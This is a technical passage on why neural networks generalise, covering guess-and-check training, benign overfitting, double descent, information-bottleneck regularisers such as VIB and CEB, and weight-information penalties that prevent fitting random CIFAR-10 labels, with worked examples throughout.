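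Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network had more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets had only 2 to 32 images. They could find weights that fitted the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. But guess-and-check, which tries random weights until it finds some that fit the training images, generalised about as well as stochastic gradient descent, and wider networks did better. They concluded that, among weights that fit the training images, those that generalise take up more volume than those that do not, so random guessing usually finds weights that generalise.

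Larger weights alone can lower the cross-entropy, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer before measuring the loss. They also compared only solutions with similar losses. When the losses were not matched, stochastic gradient descent did much better than guessing, because most networks found by guessing had higher losses. Stochastic gradient descent therefore still has the advantage of reaching low losses.

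Guess-and-check would also take far too long on the full CIFAR-10 training set. If each guess had an even chance of classifying each image correctly, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion attempts, and each further image would double that number. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that try small changes to the weights and keep the improvements. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent, but these methods do not sample solutions in proportion to volume. The volume explanation is so far well supported for tiny training sets and less certain for 50,000 images.

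*Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes, more specifically, that common architectures produce simple functions for most random weights. In its experiments, guess-and-check still generalised when the squared loss replaced cross-entropy, but it failed with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions, so low training loss was not enough by itself. Because guess-and-check generalised without gradient descent or cross-entropy, the result is also evidence against margin maximisation being necessary.

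A counting argument explains how random exact fits could generalise. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible weight settings computes the correct function. These settings fit any correctly labelled training set. A setting with an error rate of at least ε on new images fits n random training images with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Among the settings that fit, the expected share of bad ones is therefore at most

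e^(−εn)/p.

With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is e^(−5,000). Even if p is as small as e^(−4,990), fewer than one exact fit in 20,000 would have an error rate above 10%. Exact fits can therefore generalise even when the correct function is extremely rare, as long as bad functions that fit the data by luck are even rarer.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use a more general version of this argument for fully connected ReLU networks. Suppose that a network with w units per layer can represent the correct function, but the actual network has W units per layer. The large network can compute the same function if w units in each layer copy the small network and ignore the other units. This fixes roughly wW weights per layer and leaves the rest almost unrestricted. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, it fixes about 10,000 of the million weights in a layer. Functions that a small network can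 represent therefore account for a much larger share of the possible weight settings than one might expect.

Earlier proofs covered weights restricted to a fixed set of values. Madhow and Wang extended them to continuous weights, which is harder because the weights must be able to vary slightly without changing the function much. For a small network of depth d, they proved that a random exact fit has an error of at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors and constants. This bound grows with the size of the large network, but more slowly than its number of weights, about W²D.

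The theorem also allows some training labels to be wrong. The proof adds units that produce a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point, so that a fairly small network can fit both the correct function and the exceptions. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is of order Wε in suitably deep networks, where W is the width. This is uninformative at realistic widths, because with W = 100 and 5% wrong labels, Wε is 5, and no error rate can exceed 1. The theorem gives a reason why exact fits can generalise, but it does not predict the accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

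None of this guarantees that a network that fits its training data exactly will generalise well. Liu and colleagues used plain gradient descent to reach an exact fit that generalised much worse, just by starting from weights that had memorised random labels.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new examples well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis that divides such a model into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the exceptions.

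Minimum-norm regression can show how a model that fits its training data exactly still generalises. Take 100 training examples, each with a true class s of +1 or −1. One feature equals s. Each example also has thousands of tiny random features whose squares add up to 10, and the random feature vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. One label is wrong. The minimum-norm solution gives the useful feature a weight of 98/110, or about 0.89, where 98 is the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, and 110 is the number of examples plus 10.

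For the mislabelled example, the useful feature contributes 0.89s, but the label is −s. The weights on its random features contribute the missing −1.89s, so the model fits the wrong label exactly. A new example's random features are almost perpendicular to those of every training example, so these weights contribute almost nothing and the prediction is about 0.89s, which has the correct sign. Memorising the wrong label does little harm because the model can store it in thousands of otherwise useless features.

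If there were only a few random features, those of different examples would overlap, and fitting one wrong label would change other predictions. More parameters can therefore make memorisation less harmful. The example assumes that the useful feature is much stronger than the random ones, but a network has to learn such a feature from the images.

Overfitting on CIFAR-10 is only partly benign. Memorising random labels did little harm to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks, but Zhang and colleagues' networks got steadily worse as the label noise increased.

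### Double descent

The harm from noisy labels depends on how easily a network can fit them. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. In some runs, they changed a share of the training labels to random incorrect classes. As the networks became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurred near the interpolation threshold, where a network can only just fit its whole training set.

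A small example shows how a model at the threshold can generalise badly. Suppose the true rule is to output the first feature, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both labels should be 1, but the second is wrongly recorded as 2. A linear model with two weights fits these two examples exactly only when w = (1, 10). For the new input (1, 1), it then predicts 11 instead of 1.

Now give each training input its own extra feature, making the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is about (1.00, 0.10, 0.00, 0.99). The weight on the last feature accounts for most of the error in the wrong label. The prediction for the new input (1, 1, 0, 0) is about 1.1. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and fitting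 even slightly noisy labels disrupts it. Larger networks have many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the noise with less disruption.

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. This number depends on the labels, the augmentation and the training time as well as on the network. The peak in test error should appear when the effective complexity is close to the number of training examples. Label noise, data augmentation and extra images all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks.

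Training a network for longer raises its effective complexity, so double descent can also occur during training. In a large ResNet-18 with 20% label noise, test error fell, rose as the network approached an exact fit, then fell again. In medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In networks too small to fit the data, test error kept falling. Nakkiran and colleagues infer that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range around the point where a network can just fit its training data. This might explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a possible gain from early stopping on ImageNet, where Inception V3 fitted 99.53% of the training images without regularisers, but not on CIFAR-10, which small Inception fits easily.

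More data can also fail to help, because it moves the threshold. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, doubling the training set did not improve test error over a range of network sizes. Networks in this range could fit the smaller set comfortably but only just fit the larger one.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) splits the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on different samples of data, and variance is how much those predictions differ. As networks grew, bias kept falling, while variance rose and then fell. Label noise increased the variance, and the total error showed a double descent only when the peak in variance was large enough to outweigh the falling bias.

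Double descent is therefore weak or absent on ordinary CIFAR-10. With the original labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that ResNet-18's test error plateaued where it had peaked with noisy labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no double descent over training time at any width when less than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), however, found a peak for five-layer convolutional networks even without added noise, and suggests that existing label errors might be responsible. Differences in the networks and training settings may also explain the conflicting results. Networks that fit CIFAR-10 easily are mostly beyond the threshold, where making them larger tends to help.

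### Does generalisation theory need rethinking?

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of these phenomena requires a new theory. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which favours simple functions in a model that can represent almost any function. He illustrates this with a polynomial Σwⱼxʲ whose training loss includes the penalty Σγʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. If γ = 2, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. A polynomial of order 150 with this kind of penalty fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

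Models other than neural networks can also fit their training data exactly and still generalise. A Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between examples, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results. It can fit the training images exactly even when some labels are wrong, and its test accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong labels increases. Wilson also notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and that it occurs in linear models.

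He also argues that bounds known for decades already explain it. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a probability P(h), with higher values for functions that have shorter descriptions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

risk(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Unlike the Rademacher bound, this one does not penalise a network for functions it could have learned but did not. If a trained network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and compresses to 1,000 bytes (about 5,500 nats), the bound on its error is about 24% with δ = 0.05. A network that fits random labels needs at least about 115,000 nats to store them, which puts the bound above 100%. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson cites a refined bound of 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. PAC-Bayes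 bounds extend the same approach.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept these theorems but think they leave out part of the explanation. Classical theory proves that a small model class generalises reliably, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it, since a different encoding can make a short description long. For example, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but varying it can match any labels on arbitrarily many suitably chosen points. They know of no theorem showing that individually simple functions generalise better regardless of the problem.

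The bound Wilson uses is valid for any choice of P(h), but it is small only if a function with a high P(h) fits the data. Wilson argues that real-world data tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks, especially large ones, are biased towards functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this a substantive assumption about the world or about how people collect datasets, and they say that calling it Occam's razor does not justify it. They mention evidence that ReLU networks' bias towards simple functions suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

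The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation, and less about the mathematics. If a particular network compresses to a small size and has low training error, its error on new images from the same source is guaranteed to be limited. This supports Wilson's view that the random-label experiments do not defeat generalisation theory as a whole. But the guarantee applies only after training has produced a compressible network that fits. It does not explain why such a network exists for photographs of frogs and trucks, or why gradient descent finds it. Wilson himself says researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors shape a network's implicit preferences.

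## How does the variational information bottleneck work?

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) adds random noise to a network's representation of each image and adds to the loss a penalty that grows as the representation reveals more about the image. Limiting this information is meant to make the network keep what predicts the label and drop the details that identify individual examples. Neither weight decay nor dropout measures how much information the network keeps from its input.

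### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal when nobody has specified which of its features matter. They used a second variable to define what is relevant. For example, a speech recording contains the words, the speaker's voice and background noise. If the second variable is the transcript, a compressed version should keep the words and can drop the rest. If the second variable is the speaker's name, the compressed version should keep features of the voice instead.

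In image classification, the signal is the image X and the second variable is the label Y. An encoder p(z|x) turns each image into a representation Z, possibly with some randomness. The information bottleneck (IB) objective is to choose the encoder that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The multiplier β sets how strongly the objective penalises information about the image. With β = 0.1, keeping one more nat about the image improves the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 nats about the label. Tishby and colleagues multiply the label term instead, so their multiplier is 1/β and large values mean little compression.

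Because Z depends on the image alone, it cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. A representation is sufficient if it contains all of that information, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(Z;X). Domb (2026) proves in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* that the list of class probabilities p(Y|x) is sufficient and minimal. Two images can therefore share a code without losing information about the label exactly when their class probabilities are equal. A blurred picture that is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog needs a different code from a clear picture of a cat.

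If each image's label is certain, the minimal sufficient representation is the label itself. For ten equally common classes, I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X) are then both 2.30 nats, and the objective equals 2.30(1 − β). No representation can do better when β is between 0 and 1, because I(Z;X) is never smaller than I(Z;Y). In theory, the best encoder therefore keeps the whole label and nothing else at any β in this range.

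### Why mutual information is hard to compute for images

The information that Z carries about the image is an average KL divergence:

I(Z;X) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))].

The encoder provides p(z|x), but p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over all possible images, weighted by their probabilities, which nobody knows. Tishby and colleagues' iterative algorithm for finding solutions needs the joint distribution of X and Y and a finite list of possible inputs. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, far too many for a table with one row for each.

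Estimating the information from a sample is also difficult, even when added noise keeps the true value finite. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, the sample size needed to guarantee a lower bound grows exponentially with the bound. With 50,000 images, the largest lower bound that can be guaranteed without such assumptions is on the order of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats.

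Estimators without this guarantee can do better, but none is reliable everywhere. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds on problems with known answers, some built from CIFAR-10 images. Each kind performed best in some settings, and small amounts of added noise could distort the estimates. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that neural estimators succeed only when a few hidden factors account for the dependence between the variables and there is enough data to detect it.

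### Replacing the two terms with bounds

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by replacing each term of the objective with a bound that a network can compute.

The first component is a noisy encoder, which outputs K means μ(x) and K standard deviations σ(x) for each image x. Z is a random draw from the normal distribution with these values. The noise limits how well Z separates images. For example, if two images have means of 0 and 0.1, a single draw hardly distinguishes them when the standard deviation is 1, but almost always does when it is 0.01. Information Dropout, a related method from the same year, multiplies the activations by noise instead.

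The label term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Computing H(Y|Z) exactly would require the true probabilities p(y|z), which again depend on all possible images. A classifier q(y|z) takes their place. Its average cross-entropy is

E[−ln q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))].

The last term is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), and

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The data determine H(Y), so lowering the cross-entropy raises the minimum amount of label information in Z. With ten equally common classes and a cross-entropy of 0.20 nats, Z contains at least 2.10 nats of information about the label.

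For the image term, a distribution r(z) of the designer's choice replaces the unknown p(z):

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z;X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The left-hand side is therefore an upper bound on I(Z;X), and exceeds it by the mismatch between r(z) and the true p(z). Alemi and colleagues fixed r(z) as a standard normal distribution. Later versions often learn r(z) along with the network, which can reduce the mismatch.

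Together, the two bounds give the VIB loss for N training images:

loss = (1/N) Σ { E[−ln q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) }.

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the noise, and the second is the information penalty. Both are averages over the training set, so they bound information about the training images and labels, not about new ones.

### The size of the penalty

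When r(z) is a standard normal distribution, each dimension of Z adds

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the penalty before the multiplication by β. Take a dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5:

½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats.

This total of 2.32 nats is roughly the information in one ten-class label. The distance of the mean from 0 contributes 2 nats, and the low noise contributes the other 0.32. At β = 0.001, the dimension adds only 0.0023 to the loss, which equals the cross-entropy when a network gives the correct class a probability of 99.77%.

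The penalty can still matter. It adds up over dimensions, so 256 dimensions like this one would add 0.59 to the loss. And once a network has fitted its training images, the cross-entropy is close to zero, so even a small penalty can be the larger part of the loss.

The bound can be loose. Suppose that the encoder gives every image the same mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5 as in the previous example. Then Z reveals nothing about the image, so I(Z;X) is zero, but the penalty is still 2.32 nats because p(z) and r(z) don't match. A learned r(z) could match p(z) and reduce the penalty to zero. A measured penalty of 50 nats therefore means that Z carries at most 50 nats about the image, and perhaps far fewer.

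### One training step

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with μ and σ, but a random draw has no derivative. The reparameterisation trick separates the randomness from the network's outputs. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set

z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε.

This z has the same distribution as before, but for a given ε it is a deterministic function of μ and σ. Its derivative with respect to μ is 1, and its derivative with respect to σ is ε. The gradient from a single draw is noisy but correct on average.

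To turn a convolutional classifier into a VIB network, replace its last layer with one that has 2K outputs and put a small classifier on top. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of images through the convolutional layers. Use the first K outputs as means, and put the other K through the function ln(1 + eᵃ), which makes them positive, to get the standard deviations.
2. Draw K values of ε for each image and compute z.
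3. Apply the classifier to z and compute the cross-entropy.
4. Compute the KL penalty from μ and σ with the formula above, add it up over the K dimensions, average it over the batch and multiply it by β.
5. Add the two parts, compute the gradient, and update the weights of the encoder and the classifier.

For example, let μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, so that z = 1.7. Suppose the cross-entropy would rise by 0.1 per unit increase in z. Its derivative is then 0.1 with respect to μ and 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06 with respect to σ. The corresponding derivatives of the penalty are μ = 2 and σ − 1/σ = −1.5, which become 0.002 and −0.0015 after multiplying by β = 0.001. The penalty therefore pushes the mean towards 0 and the standard deviation up towards 1. The cross-entropy tends to reduce the noise, because too much noise causes mistakes. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information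 Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, describe the same balance in a method closely related to VIB, where training settles on a noise level above zero.

To classify a new image, one can average the predictions over several draws of z (Alemi and colleagues used 12) or use the mean μ(x) without noise.

### Small, moderate and large β

Alemi and colleagues trained a network with a 256-dimensional representation on MNIST at many values of β. When β was very small, the standard deviations shrank towards zero, making the network almost deterministic. Test error was then higher than training error, as in an ordinary overfitted network. Lowering β let more information into the representation and raised the information it carried about the labels on the training set, but not necessarily on the test set.

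The best results came at β between 0.001 and 0.01, a range over which the penalty fell from about 100 bits to about 10. That is far less than an image contains, but 16 bits are enough to single out one of the 60,000 training images. A limit near 100 bits therefore does not by itself prevent the representation from identifying individual images, although the noise may make this harder.

The error rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01. The representation then carried less than 3.32 bits, too little to distinguish ten classes. If β is large enough, the network reduces the penalty to zero by giving every image a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier can only guess.

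Under the exact objective, the encoder should not collapse at such a low β, because the best encoder keeps the whole label at any value below 1. The cause must therefore be the approximations or the training. One possible cause is the initial standard deviations. They were about 0.007, which gives a penalty of 4.5 nats per dimension even if the means are zero, or about 1,150 nats in total. At β = 0.01 this adds 11.5 to the loss, five times the cross-entropy of a network that guesses. Early training may therefore have added so much noise that the signal was lost before the classifier had learned to use it.

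With a two-dimensional representation, Alemi and colleagues could draw each test image's distribution as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. Ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped first, while those for different digits stayed apart and the classifier still worked well. At larger values of β, ellipses for different digits overlapped too.

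### The original MNIST result

For their main comparison, Alemi and colleagues used a fully connected network, without convolutional layers or data augmentation. They trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 200 epochs and tested on the standard 10,000 test images. The VIB run used no other regulariser. The comparison included label smoothing and the confidence penalty, which penalises low-entropy (very confident) predictions.

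| Method | Test error | Misclassified test images |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.38% | 138 |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 134 |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 136 |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 140 |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | 113 |

VIB made 25 fewer errors than the baseline on 10,000 images, and 21 fewer than dropout. Its advantage over the baseline was 0.25 percentage points, while chance alone can move an error rate near 1.3% by about 0.2 points either way on that many images. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the networks classified the same images.

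Differences in tuning matter about as much. The confidence penalty's error was 1.17% in the original experiments and 1.36% in the rerun, a difference Alemi and colleagues attribute to slightly different hyperparameters. VIB's error of 1.13% is better than the original figure by four test images. The training set also included the images usually held back for choosing settings, so if test error guided the choice of β, the 1.13% is slightly optimistic. Alemi and colleagues concluded only that VIB is a decent regulariser, and wrote that showing it to be the best would take many more experiments.

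"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" also tests VIB on ImageNet, but only in new layers trained on 1,536 features per image from an already trained convolutional network. These layers reached 78.75% accuracy without VIB and 80.12% with β = 0.01, where the penalty term was about 45 bits per image. The original network, with its own final layer, reached 80.4%, so VIB improved the new layers but did not beat the original network. Because the convolutional layers were already trained, the experiment did not test whether the penalty stops them from memorising.

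### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The IB objective both rewards and penalises information about the label. Any label information in Z is also information about the image, because Z gets it from the image:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

The last term is the information that Z carries about the image beyond its label, such as the colour of a frog or the angle of a truck. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed penalising only this part. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimises

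I(Z;X|Y) − e^ρ I(Z;Y),

where a larger ρ means less compression. Fischer calls the ideal outcome the minimum necessary information: Z contains everything the image reveals about the label, and I(Z;X|Y) is zero.

To convert ρ to β, substitute the identity above into the IB objective, which becomes

(1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X|Y).

Dividing by 1 − β leaves a weight of β/(1 − β) on the information beyond the label. In the CEB objective, the corresponding weight is e^(−ρ). Setting the two equal gives

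β = 1/(1 + e^ρ).

| ρ | Equivalent β | Weight on information beyond the label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The best VIB setting on MNIST, β = 0.001, corresponds to ρ = 6.9. This is a much weaker bottleneck than ρ = 0, which Fischer treats as the natural target.

The exact CEB and IB objectives are equivalent, but their trainable versions are not. CEB replaces the single distribution r(z) with one distribution per class, b(z|y), and learns these along with the network. The loss is

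cross-entropy + e^(−ρ) E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y))].

Suppose the encoder gives a frog image a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learned distribution for frogs has a mean of 1.8 and the same standard deviation. The penalty is 0.2²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.08 nats, compared with 2.32 nats under VIB with a standard normal. Frog encodings can lie far from truck encodings without adding to the penalty, as long as the frog encodings lie close to one another. The class distributions depend on the label, but the network uses them only in training, so it can classify new images without knowing their labels.

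Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, describe a simple version. They add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the network's output f(x) and learn one centre m_y per class. The penalty is half the squared distance between f(x) and the centre for x's class. They found that when ρ is low, networks with too little capacity collapse to guessing on every dataset they tried, and that the best ρ moves towards 0 as networks get larger.

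A penalty on information beyond the label does not limit how much Z contains about the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, therefore use the VIB and CEB penalties together, each with its own weight. They argue that a single limit on I(Z;X) cannot control how the information divides between the label and other detail. For example, two encoders might each keep 5 nats, one with 2.3 about the label and 2.7 of other detail, and the other with 1 and 4.

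Fischer compared CEB and VIB on Fashion-MNIST, training four networks of each type at seven values of ρ from −1 to 5. CEB was more accurate than VIB at every value. At ρ = 0, a lower bound on I(Z;X) peaked for both methods at about 2.3 nats, the information in a ten-class label. This setting is equivalent to a β of 0.5, which is 50 times the value at which the MNIST network began to fail, but the VIB networks still learned, though noticeably less well than the CEB networks. A β that works well for one network and dataset may therefore not suit another.

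The reason for CEB's advantage is not clear. In *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, Geiger and Fischer (2020) showed that neither CEB's bound nor VIB's is tighter in general, although Fischer and Alemi had described CEB as a tighter approximation of the IB objective. CEB has to match a separate distribution for every class, which can add to its error, but errors in the classifier loosen its bound less than they loosen VIB's. If all the learned parts are flexible enough, both bounds come close to the exact objective. Geiger and Fischer conclude that CEB may be easier to optimise, or may be a useful loss whether or not it approximates the IB objective well.

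## Does limiting the information in the weights stop a network from fitting random labels?

Limiting the information in the weights, rather than in the representation, stops convolutional networks from fitting random labels if the limit is strong enough, at least when training does not start from weights that already store those labels. The penalty strength needed in experiments on CIFAR-10 roughly matches the theoretical prediction. But these methods penalise an upper bound on the information, and the bound used in the CIFAR-10 experiments is infinite unless one drops a constant from it.

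### How cross-entropy rewards memorisation

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, split the expected training loss into four parts. Let x be the training images, y their labels, w the trained weights and θ the unknown process that generated the data. Summed over the training set,

cross-entropy = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + E[KL(p(y|x,w) ‖ q(y|x,w))] − I(y;w|x,θ).

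- **Intrinsic error**, H(y|x,θ), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows θ.
- **Sufficiency**, I(θ;y|x,w), is what the labels reveal about θ that the weights have failed to capture.
- **Efficiency**, the KL term, is the distance between the network's predictions q and the best predictions p that anyone could make from its weights.
- **Overfitting**, I(y;w|x,θ), is what the weights store about these particular labels beyond what θ explains.

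Only the overfitting term has a minus sign, so a network can lower its loss by memorising. When the labels are random, memorising is the only way to do better than guessing. The intrinsic error for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels is 115,000 nats, which is all the information in the labels. The sufficiency and efficiency terms cannot be negative, so the loss can reach zero only if the weights store all 115,000 nats.

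Adding the overfitting term back to the loss would remove this incentive, but nobody can compute it without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto instead penalise a larger quantity, all the information that the weights hold about the training set D:

loss = cross-entropy + β I(w;D).

This penalty also discourages useful learning, because the weights need some information about D to capture θ. But this useful information cannot exceed the entropy of θ, however many images there are, whereas the information needed to memorise random labels grows in proportion to the number of images.

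### The threshold at β = 1

Suppose that a network is guessing on a random ten-class label, with a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats. Memorising the label lowers the cross-entropy to zero, which saves 2.30 nats. It also adds at least 2.30 nats to the information in the weights, which costs β × 2.30. The loss therefore changes by

2.30(β − 1).

Memorising a label lowers the loss only when β is below 1. For example, it lowers the loss by 1.15 nats when β is 0.5 but raises it by 2.30 nats when β is 2. The threshold of 1 does not depend on the number of images, the number of classes or the design of the network.

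The cross-entropy here is a sum over the training set. Most training code averages it instead, which makes the equivalent penalty β/N per nat, or 0.00002 for CIFAR-10 at the threshold.

A network can learn real labels under a stronger penalty than random ones, because one pattern helps with many images. Suppose a network could store the pattern in CIFAR-10 in 10,000 nats, lowering the cross-entropy from 2.30 to 0.30 nats per image. Over 50,000 images, the total reduction would be 100,000 nats, so learning the pattern would lower the penalised loss at any β below 10. With β between 1 and 10, the network would learn the pattern but not memorise exceptions. With only 5,000 images, the reduction would be 10,000 nats, and no β would let the network learn the pattern without also memorising exceptions.

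### A penalty that a network can compute

Computing I(w;D) exactly would require the distribution of trained weights over all possible training sets. Achille and Soatto replace this distribution with a fixed one, the prior p(w), and penalise

KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)),

where q(w|D) is the distribution of weights that training produces on D. On average this is at least I(w;D), for the same reason that the VIB penalty is at least I(Z;X).

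For q(w|D) to be a distribution, the weights must be random. Each weight is a learned mean multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm has variance α, which training also adjusts. The prior is log-uniform, meaning that it spreads weights evenly over orders of magnitude: a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. With these choices, the penalty is

−½ Σ ln αᵢ + constant,

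with one term for each weight. Reducing a weight's α from 1 to 0.01 adds 2.30 nats, as much as one random label contains. Precise weights are therefore expensive and noisy ones cheap. During training, the cross-entropy tends to reduce the noise on weights that matter for the predictions, and the penalty increases it everywhere else.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Achille and Soatto trained a small AlexNet on 28 by 28 central crops of CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels. They used no augmentation, weight decay or other regulariser, and trained for 360 epochs in batches of 500 to keep the noise from stochastic gradient descent low. The network fitted the labels at small β, but as β increased, it switched abruptly near β = 1 to fitting almost none of them. This happened for training sets of various sizes.

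In a repeat of the test with 10,000 random labels, the small AlexNet, All-CNN and a ResNet all changed from complete fitting to underfitting at similar values of β, somewhat before 1. The ResNet's transition was sharp and close to 1. The agreement between such different networks supports the theory, because the threshold does not depend on how many parameters a network has.

To measure how much information a network needs to memorise a label, Achille and Soatto fixed β at 0.1, trained on 30,000 images and varied the share of corrupted labels. The penalty rose with corruption, and fully random labels needed about 3 nats more per image than the original ones, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.30. This difference may explain why the transitions occur at smaller values of β than predicted. If storing a label adds 3 nats to the penalty, memorising it lowers the total loss only when β is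 below 2.30/3, or about 0.77. This estimate is rough because the information needed per label could differ at larger values of β.

With true labels, networks could still overfit when β was below 1, but over a wide range of values above 1 they fitted the data without overfitting much. Test accuracy was highest near β = 1. The information the network needed levelled off as the training set grew, as expected if the network is learning a pattern of limited size.

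Achille and Soatto also compared β with network size as a way to control overfitting, training All-CNN on true labels without augmentation. Adding filters lowered the test error until it levelled off, and it did not rise even for the largest networks. Varying β gave the textbook U-shaped curve, with high test error when the weights held too little or too much information. In this experiment, the information in the weights was a better guide to overfitting than the number of weights.

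The boundary's exact position depends partly on how well training worked. Achille and Soatto tried two learning rates and kept the better one, and found that networks with small training sets could fit random labels only at the higher rate. A network may fail to fit because memorising the labels would not lower its loss, or because training missed the weights that fit.

### Sparse Variational Dropout

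Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov tested a closely related penalty in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, and their experiment helps to separate these explanations. They gave every weight its own Gaussian noise, with a variance of α times the square of the weight's mean, and used the same log-uniform prior and the equivalent of β = 1. As α grows, the noise swamps the weight and the penalty falls, so training tends to remove any weight that improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. They deleted weights with ln α above 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 95%.

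VGG-like networks could fit random CIFAR-10 labels even with ordinary dropout. Sparse Variational Dropout removed every weight when the labels were random, and the network gave the same prediction for every image. With the true labels, the method kept about one weight in 48, and the network's test error was 7.3%, the same as the full network's.

This result fits the theory, although it is more extreme than a modest penalty might suggest. At β = 1, memorising a random label lowers the cross-entropy by at most as much as it raises the information penalty. Because the computable penalty overstates the information, it usually rises by more than the cross-entropy falls, so the total loss is lowest when the weights store no information about the data.

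However, the outcome depended on the starting point. When Molchanov and colleagues started the method from a network that had already memorised the random labels, the network still fitted them after further training. Its objective was worse than that of the empty network, but gradient descent did not reach the empty network from there. The true-label runs also began with a trained network, in their case one trained with dropout and weight decay, because the VGG-like network lost too many weights early in training and underfitted when started from random weights. The difference between keeping one weight in 48 on true labels and none on random labels may therefore be partly due to where each run began. Molchanov and colleagues wrote that the apparent preference for generalisation needed more thorough investigation.

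A later method, described in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2017), puts noise on the outputs of units and filters, and removes whole units instead of single weights. With random labels, it removed every unit from a LeNet on MNIST and from a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10. Its prior is a proper probability distribution, unlike the log-uniform prior on all positive numbers, so the result does not depend on using an improper prior.

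### LIMIT and partly wrong labels
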